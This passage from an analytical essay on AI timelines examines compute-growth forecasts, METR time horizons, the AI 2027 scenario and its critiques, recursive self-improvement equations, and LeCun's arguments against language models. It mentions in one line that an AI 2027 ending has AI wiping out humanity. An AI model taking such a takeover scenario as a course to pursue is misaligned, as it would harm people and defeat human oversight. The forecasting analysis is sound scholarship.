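Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but differ in compute, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The researchers inferred most of the models' horizons from other benchmarks. Using the same slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model divided compute between size and data. The line flattened a little at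 the top, which would mean that each further doubling of compute multiplies the horizon by a smaller factor. They do not consider the test decisive.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information. In those projections, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. The forecast assumes that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend predicts. Distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower pace. If the flattening is real, even a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

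These delays are calculated from the seven-month trend, but progress has since been faster. At seven months per doubling, GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would have grown to a 40-hour week in January 2028. GPT-6 Astra apparently reached that level in September 2026. At the four-month rate, the 50% horizon reaches a month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, and the 80% horizon reaches a month in mid-2028, roughly when the slowdown begins. A slowdown in 2028 would therefore mainly affect longer tasks and those that require higher reliability, which matter most for transforming the economy.

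The model also assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress. Adding researchers changes little, since halving the growth of compute would still cut the horizon's growth by about 45%. But the model assumes that AI can't speed up the research without more compute, and a November 2026 METR report on Anthropic casts doubt on that assumption. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. For a year at one company, then, progress seems not to have been strictly proportional to compute. The index consists of easily checked tasks, though, and METR notes that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

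### Power, chips, data and latency up to 2030

Whether compute can keep growing depends on factories and power stations as well as budgets. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each possible bottleneck would allow. If compute grows about fourfold a year, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4.

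| Bottleneck | Largest run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power for a single site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power for sites spread across the United States (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips (the equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s) | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³¹ |
| Data (text, images, video and generated data) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

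Power is the tightest limit. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations and drew about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. Sevilla and colleagues expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, arithmetic with fewer digits to double that efficiency, and developers to train for three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or nearly 6 gigawatts. That is slightly more than they thought one site could supply, so a developer would probably have to connect several.

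Chip production is limited less by etching the processors than by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. Data looks less scarce here than in the estimates of public text, because images, video and generated data add to the supply. Latency, the time that calculations and signals take to pass through the network, limits model size because training steps must run one after another. Past a certain size, training could not finish in a reasonable time, however many chips the developer owned.

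Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, but left open whether anyone would pay for it. Cotra's 2022 revision used a price of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar in 2025. If that improves by 32% a year, the run would cost roughly $13 billion in 2030. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a developer's research compute, which would bring the cost of all research compute to about $130 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, so spending that much would require either several more years of fast growth or investors willing to wait a long time for returns.

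Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in compute will slow because lead times are increasing. A developer that wants a much larger data centre has to order it earlier, before it knows whether the previous one has paid off, which makes the investment riskier.

By 2026, training runs seem to have fallen behind the trend without reaching any of these limits. Fourfold growth a year from GPT-4 would have reached about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026. GPT-4.5 was close to the trend in early 2025, but Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than a twenty-sixth of the trend value. Some developer may have trained a far larger model without publishing the figure, but more likely, companies spent the compute on reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers.

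The size of a single run is a poor measure of whether the continuation premise holds, because Whitfill and colleagues' model depends on a developer's total research compute, which can keep growing after the largest run stops growing. The physical limits also apply to that total, because experiments need the same chips and electricity.

The closest thing to an inside view is METR's review at Anthropic, which gave it access to data on training and compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the review. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders can't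 check the conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, it covers only one company and ends before 2028, when OpenAI's projections show growth slowing.

### How short-term forecasts turned out

Forecasts for a single year can be checked quickly. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best results AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the sample was far from typical.

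| Measure | When they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
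| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. The median forecaster expected enormous gains, and they mostly happened. Two forecasts were almost exact, and the largest error, on cybersecurity, was an underestimate. o3's results partly explain this accuracy, because they appeared while the survey was open and had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%.

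The forecasters were less accurate about public concern and revenue than about benchmarks. They expected three times as much public concern as there was, and half as much revenue. The revenue figure they had received was out of date, but that explains only part of the miss. Had they started from the correct $6.4 billion and tripled it, as the more optimistic among them might have, they would have predicted $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, came closer on OpenAI's revenue. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the forecast as $18 billion and the result as about $20 billion. Sceptics who say that benchmark gains have no economic value have to explain this revenue growth, although revenue measures what customers will pay for, not whether a model can do a whole job.

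Forecasts of METR's own measure also erred in both directions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, so doubling every seven months would have given the best model of February 2026 a horizon of about 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the forecast. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for a jump to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, based on larger training runs and more reinforcement learning. GPT-5 fell well short, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

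This record supports extrapolating benchmarks for a year or so, but it is less useful for longer forecasts. In the survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than those who expected it later, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Some people in the later group also expect benchmark scores to keep rising quickly but doubt that high scores will translate into the ability to do most jobs, so another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not resolve that disagreement.

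## AI 2027 and the claim that AI will speed up AI research

Developers who run short of chips, text or ideas could still make fast progress if their own models did the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its scenario AI 2027 around that possibility and published it in April 2025. The scenario describes month by month how OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates its programming and then the rest of its research, and builds a superintelligent system by the end of 2027. In one of its endings, AI eventually wipes out humanity. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks.

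Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve at a steady rate. In AI 2027, AI systems take over the work of improving them, and the rate rises. AI 2027 therefore doesn't need the innovation premise as a separate assumption, because the AI systems it forecasts produce the innovations, but it does need an assumption about how much they speed up the research.

The year in the title was earlier than some of the forecasters' median estimates at publication. According to AXRP's interview with one of them, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's dates were close to the median of the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the writing began. By publication, Lifland's median for the first milestone was 2030, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028.

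### From coding to superintelligence

That first milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and thirty times as fast. The company must also be able to run thirty copies per human researcher on 5% of its compute. The AI doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed supply of hardware. They then estimated how much faster algorithms would improve with AI doing some or all of the work.

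| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic progress (people alone = 1) | Time to the next milestone for people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher (equals the best human researcher) | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (far better than any human researcher) | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
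| Artificial superintelligence (far better than the best human at every cognitive task) | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

The times in the last column add up to 118 years. To see how these fit into one year, suppose the speed rises smoothly from *v*₀ to *v*₁ over a step that would take people *T* years, by the same percentage for each equal piece of progress. The step then takes

$$\frac{T}{\ln(v_1/v_0)}\left(\frac{1}{v_0}-\frac{1}{v_1}\right)$$

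which gives about five months for the first step, under four for the second and two for the third, or ten months altogether. If people would need twice as long for every step, the total is twenty months. But if the speed rose to 25 and stayed there, the total would be five years, and if it stayed at 5, almost 24 years. The forecast depends much more on the speed-up growing 400-fold than on the 118 years.

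Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that their estimates were highly uncertain. Their 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years of human research, and their interval for the arrival of superintelligence extends beyond 2100.

AI 2027 bases its fivefold speed-up on coding becoming about a hundred times as fast, while people still wait for experiments to finish and discuss what to try next. If coding took up half of research time, that alone would not quite double the overall pace. Other gains, such as more flexible prioritisation among projects, bring the estimate to five. The 25-fold estimate relies mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

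The sufficiency premise matters most in the step from coder to researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% probability that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, and 55% that it would learn the missing skills from new training tasks. They gave the remaining 30% to a scientific obstacle, such as a need to learn from much less data or to judge research that no program can grade, and guessed that people would need about five years to overcome it. From this point on, the forecast doesn't need the continuation premise, because it assumes no further growth in training compute.

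### Two ways to date the superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two models to estimate when AI will reach the first milestone, a superhuman coder. One extends METR's time horizons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, assumes a first doubling time of about 4.5 months, and calculates when the horizon will be long enough. Lifland put the required horizon at ten years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

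AI 2027's preferred model starts when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. It then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tidy problems and real work at an AI company. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates. All figures are in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
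| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no automatic tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed and low cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's estimates add up to about three and a half years, and FutureSearch's to just over six. FutureSearch's forecasters expected AI to handle long tasks sooner than Lifland did, but they estimated that learning to work without feedback would take three times as long. In METR's November 2026 results, models did poorly on tasks that call for judgement, which suggests that the extra caution about work without feedback was warranted.

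The first model gave Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. The second gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. In each model, 2027 was one of the most likely years. The distributions have long tails of late dates, so the most likely year can come well before the median.

### Doublings that get shorter

In the first model, Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to doublings that get shorter and 10% to doublings that get longer, while Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. In the original forecast's faster-than-exponential case, "each successive doubling takes 10% less time".

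If the first doubling takes *T*₀, the next takes 0.9*T*₀, the one after that 0.81*T*₀, and so on. The time for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

$$T_0\left(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{\,n-1}\right)=10\,T_0\left(1-0.9^{\,n}\right)$$

As *n* grows, 0.9 to the power *n* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10*T*₀, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028.

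Because of this shape, the starting point hardly matters. The table shows the time to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold from the real starting horizon and from an absurdly short one. Both calculations leave out any speedup from AI doing research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
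| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the starting time horizon sixty billion times shorter delays the forecast date by more than thirteen years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last.

The date depends heavily on the 10% figure, however. At 15% the horizon becomes infinite in September 2027, and at 5% in September 2032. Lifland and Jurkovic originally used 10% in every simulation in which doubling times shrink, and did not allow for uncertainty about it until a revision in May 2025.

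### A physicist's objections

The longest critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), came from a pseudonymous computational physicist two months after AI 2027 was published. The physicist derived the fixed end date and argued that nothing in the evidence justified this particular curve. A Reddit user had run the code with the 15-nanosecond start, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

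The same test shows that the criticism can be overstated. The median moved to 2035, about eight years later than in the published forecast, because roughly half the simulations had no shrinking doublings and did respond to the starting point. Lifland also argued that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should give less probability to shrinking doublings. That is reasonable, but it means the curve applies only above some horizon, and he had no data to locate it. In his May revision, the shrinking could begin at various later points. titotal found this version even harder to justify, because a recent speed-up in the data could no longer be evidence for shrinking that had not yet begun.

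Several curves fit METR's eleven data points about equally well, if one accepts plausible reasons for ignoring some of them. titotal drew six such curves, without endorsing any, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Curve for the 80% horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's shrinking doublings, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
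| Constant doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Slow, steady acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at about 10 hours | never | never |

The two fastest curves have already failed. In September 2026 even the best public model's 50% horizon was apparently only about a working week.

A comparison over the first year gives a similar result. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed either a constant doubling time of 4.5 months or doubling times that shrink. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025, the first assumption leads to 95 minutes a year later and the second to 115 minutes. METR's long-run pace of seven months per doubling would have led to 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 70 minutes, so progress was slower than Lifland and Jurkovic assumed but faster than the long-run trend. The comparison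 is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Some of the other objections concerned the code. The model assumed that AI was already making research about 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it, in Lifland's estimate, 8.5 times as fast. Halfway between the two, the code gave a speed of

$$1.1\times\left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{0.5}=3.06$$

Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, the contribution of AI, which gives

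$$1+0.1\times\left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{0.5}=1.87$$

In the simulations, AI that was far from being a superhuman coder therefore tripled the speed of research. The mistake came to light when titotal ran the equation backwards in time. The equation implied that research in 2025 was already about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%.

The preferred model had a different weakness. Its write-up fits an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and assumes that the curve levels off at 2.0, a third above the estimated score of the best human. If the ceiling were 1.4, the curve would never reach that human score. The simulations used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of using the curve. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those choices.

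### The reply, and what the data can decide

In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted several corrections. They had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for them. The interpolation error alone had made the median nine months too early. Together with other improvements, the corrections moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

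The AI Futures Project defended publishing the model, arguing that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. It pointed out that military planners learn from war games about an invasion of Taiwan without expecting to predict the war. titotal had advised people to make plans that would work even under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agreed, but added that such plans must also work if AGI arrives soon.

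Lifland and titotal still disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. Lifland now thinks the chance that the doublings get shorter should have been put above 45%. He argues first that an AI better than people at every task has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, and that the horizon can become infinite at a finite level of effective compute only if the doublings get shorter. Second, he argues that a person who can manage a thousand-year project could probably manage a two-thousand-year one, because long tasks draw on the same skills of planning and correcting mistakes. titotal suspects the opposite for language models, which learn from examples, because the internet has far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

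Lifland's first argument shows that the trend must bend somewhere if AI is to surpass people at tasks of every length, but not that the bend had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right size. For software tasks with easily checked results, which are only part of research, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* claims that the bend has already begun, because a model that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can work on a task of almost any length.

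METR's figures cannot yet show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months, the rate reported in November 2026, gives about five and a half doublings in twenty months. A first doubling of 4.5 months, with each later one 10% shorter, gives the same number. The two curves then separate quickly, because the shrinking doublings would take only two and a half months by then. Another year of measurements should distinguish them, if METR can make tasks that are long enough.

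### The forecast moves back, then forward

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both earlier models. It ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of the date, so slower growth in compute slows the trend. It also accounts for the compute researchers need for experiments, and for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which the old model had accidentally omitted. If each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, and both models use Lifland's central estimates, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moves from January 2027 to December 2031.

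| Reason for the change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| New estimates, mainly for the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need compute | about 1 year |

Only about seven months of the delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from changes to the model, so comparing the first forecast with the data every month would have shown little reason to revise it by five years. Lifland added a year and a half to the new model's date for automated coding to allow for data shortages and mistakes he had not found. His final median was mid-2032, and his 90th percentile was 2085.

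Kokotajlo's forecast still depends on the shape of the curve. When he assumed that every doubling takes the same time, his date for an automated coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff, moved five years later, to 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. He also thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two, because developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. METR's measurements had shown no such slowdown by November 2026.

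In early 2026, the forecasters graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and weighting each prediction equally raises the average pace to 75%. At 65%, the period of automated research and rapid progress, which takes a year in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in compute and staff slows. The forecasters also observed that AI was helping a great deal with coding but less with other parts of AI research.

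By then, newspapers were reporting a postponement. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A later update from the project moved the dates slightly earlier again.

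METR's report on Anthropic then led to another round of revised forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, so that forecast must be at least that high. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also predicts very rapid progress soon. Zvi thinks the shorter timelines are roughly right but complains that many people were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

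Kokotajlo's forecast was thus close to the scenario's dates again within about twenty months of publication. This shows how far a careful forecaster's estimate can move while the event is still in the future. It doesn't vindicate the original model, which had real errors, or show that the longer dates were wrong.

### When software progress sustains itself

A superhuman AI researcher might not set off the explosive progress in the second half of AI 2027, because each software improvement is harder to find than the last. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth consider a case where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Progress accelerates if every doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

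The equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used for algorithmic progress shows why. With AI researchers *R* in place of compute for experiments, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\propto R^{\lambda}A^{-b}$$

where *A* is software efficiency, *λ* measures how much additional researchers contribute, and *b* how quickly ideas become harder to find. On fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers is proportional to *A*, and so

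$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{\lambda-b}$$

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*b* − *λ*) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if *λ* is larger than *b*. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*b* is the number of times efficiency doubles when effort doubles once.

In Davidson and Eth's illustration, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so *λ* is 1. An *r* of 1.2 then shortens each doubling by 11%. As in the time-horizon model, infinitely many doublings would take a finite time, about nine times as long as the first. An *r* of 0.8 lengthens each doubling by 19%. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take six times as long as the first if *r* is 1.2 and 25 times as long if it is 0.8. Real growth would stop at some physical limit, but a modest error in *r* could still make a forecast wrong about whether there is an explosion.

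Estimates are close enough to 1 to leave the answer open. Whitfill and colleagues used 0.95, but applied it to compute for experiments rather than to researchers. The AI Futures Project now looks at research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In its central case, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research take 20% longer than the last. In AI 2027, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Doublings got shorter in 38% of the new simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in AI 2027.

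Progress could still be fast without a self-sustaining loop, because developers would keep buying chips and automating more of the work. With Lifland's estimates, the new model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of automated coding. Lifland himself puts the chance at 60%, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing.

### Whether researchers can do without compute

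Davidson and Eth's condition is hard to meet if research needs experiments as well as researchers, since better software multiplies the researchers but not the chips. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a function such as

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is effective research effort, *L* is research labour, *K* is compute for experiments, and *ρ* sets how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose *Y*, *L* and *K* all start at 1, and AI multiplies labour by a thousand while compute stays the same. If *ρ* is 0.5, research effort rises 266-fold. If *ρ* is −1, it almost doubles, and adding more labour can never raise it above 2.

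In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on AI companies to test which case applies, and the result depended on how they measured research compute. When they counted it in the ordinary way, labour replaced it easily, which allows an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. But labour hardly replaced it at all when they measured it by how many experiments near the size of the leading models it could run, and that would stop an explosion early.

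The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good guides to large models. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that they often are not, because some of the most valuable methods show their advantage only at scale. This favours the second specification. But researchers can learn to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, as they do with scaling laws, and an AI that is better at research might do this more skilfully than people.

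Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what it would take to speed up research 2,500-fold with limited compute. AI would have to choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run them on a twenty-fifth of the compute. The essay calls any one of these a remarkable achievement. In AI 2027, research runs 2,000 times as fast by the time superintelligence arrives, so the scenario requires combined gains of about this size.

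### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Ramez Naam, who had criticised the extrapolation of METR's time horizons, turned to this feedback loop in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He calls for better data and admits that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

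Naam's most striking figures come from OpenAI's reports on its own research. The company was using 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. On average, each doubling of tokens per researcher went with about 7% more experiments.

These numbers are good evidence against treating token use as a measure of research, but weaker evidence about the loop itself. A company with a fixed share of chips for experiments cannot run many more of them however capable its models are, so the figures may reflect the compute bottleneck more than any weakness in the models. A count of experiments also leaves out improvements in their quality, which the AI Futures Project expects to produce most of the acceleration. OpenAI reported the data itself, so outsiders can't check what it counted as an experiment.

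After Naam's first essay came out, METR reported that Anthropic's capability index had begun to rise 1.9 times as fast, which is evidence in the other direction. AI 2027 attributes half of all progress in 2024 to algorithms and half to compute. On that split, if compute kept its old pace and AI labour caused the whole speed-up, algorithms would have had to improve roughly 2.8 times as fast, since half of 2.8 plus a half is 1.9. For comparison, a superhuman coder in AI 2027 makes algorithms improve five times as fast.

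Even if the comparison is sound, some of the speed-up may have come from better training tasks or more staff rather than AI labour. According to Naam, Anthropic also says that more powerful AI has been key to keeping up its current pace. If so, some of AI's contribution is offsetting the growing difficulty of the research, as the *b* in the equation implies.

In his second essay, Naam disputes the value of *λ*, which Davidson and Eth set to 1 in their illustration. Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also stressed the advantages of a huge number of AI workers that can pass on knowledge perfectly. But in the experiments Naam reviews, adding agents to a team mainly makes it faster. The team's ability to solve harder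 problems grows at best with the logarithm of the number of agents, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount, and sometimes that ability levels off.

With logarithmic returns, *λ* falls towards zero as the number of agents grows, so it eventually drops below any positive value of *b* and the loop dies out. The best-known apparent counterexample is OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents, working for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Naam replies that the announcement doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents added.

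His argument is strongest for single hard problems that need a new idea. Much of AI research consists of separate experiments, and he accepts that independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of workers. But those experiments need chips, so compute most limits the work that agents can most easily divide among themselves. For the AI 2027 forecast to hold, either new ideas must come faster as the number of agents grows, or each experiment must yield much more.

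A single jump in speed, even one as large as Anthropic's, is compatible with either view. Companies could adopt good coding agents once, double their speed, and continue at the new rate. In a self-sustaining loop, the speed-up would keep increasing from one generation of models to the next without faster growth in compute. METR has compared only two periods at one company, which is too few to show whether that is happening.

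## World models and other proposed replacements for language models

The faster AI research that AI 2027 describes leads to general ability only if researchers are improving a kind of system that can reach it. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models are the wrong kind. He left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs in Paris to build an alternative. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and still had no product in June.

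The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* repeats remarks LeCun made to Wired. He said that language models were becoming very good at writing code and would find many more uses, but that this would not lead to human-level intelligence.

### Errors that accumulate

A language model writes one token at a time and can't delete what it has written. LeCun infers that long answers must go wrong. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that these errors are independent. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

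$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a formula from LeCun's slides that calculates the chance an answer is right from its length and the error rate per token. At one error per thousand tokens, the formula gives a 37% chance for an answer of 1,000 tokens and less than a one-in-a-million chance for an answer of 14,000 tokens, the length that Khatri and colleagues allowed their reasoning models.

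Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors in real systems are independent and permanent. A LessWrong post, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, replies that a model can notice and correct a wrong answer it has written, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Results from reasoning models support this reply. OpenAI's o1 did much better at competition mathematics when it reasoned for longer. If every error were permanent, longer reasoning would have lowered its score.

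LeCun's formula works better for whole tasks. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results look roughly as if an AI agent had a constant chance of failing for each additional minute the task would take a human. With a constant failure rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 9 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours. METR's 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was fairly close, at a little over 2 hours, when METR disregarded failures on very short tasks. But the 50% horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both write one token at a time. On Ord's assumption, the failure rate fell by the same factor.

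LeCun favours energy-based models, which could score complete answers and choose the best instead of committing to one token after another. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains the computational problem with this approach. A language model only has to compare the tokens in its vocabulary at each step, which takes little computation. To turn scores for complete answers into probabilities, an energy-based model would have to add up the scores of every possible answer, and there are far too many, so changing the design moves the difficulty instead of removing it.

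### A child's eyes and a library of text

LeCun also compares the data that models and children learn from. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his arithmetic. A large language model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly a megabyte a second:

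$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{6} \approx 6 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes}$$

In four years, the child has therefore taken in about as much visual data as the model gets from all its training text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun was still using the comparison in July 2026.

The numbers are reasonable. At four bytes a token, 10¹⁴ bytes is 25 trillion tokens, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for a model with GPT-4.5's estimated compute. The inference drawn from these numbers is weaker. Most of the visual data carries little new information, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, and people born blind develop normal intelligence without almost all of it. Developers have also stopped training on text alone, so the argument applies to fewer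 of the leading models every year.

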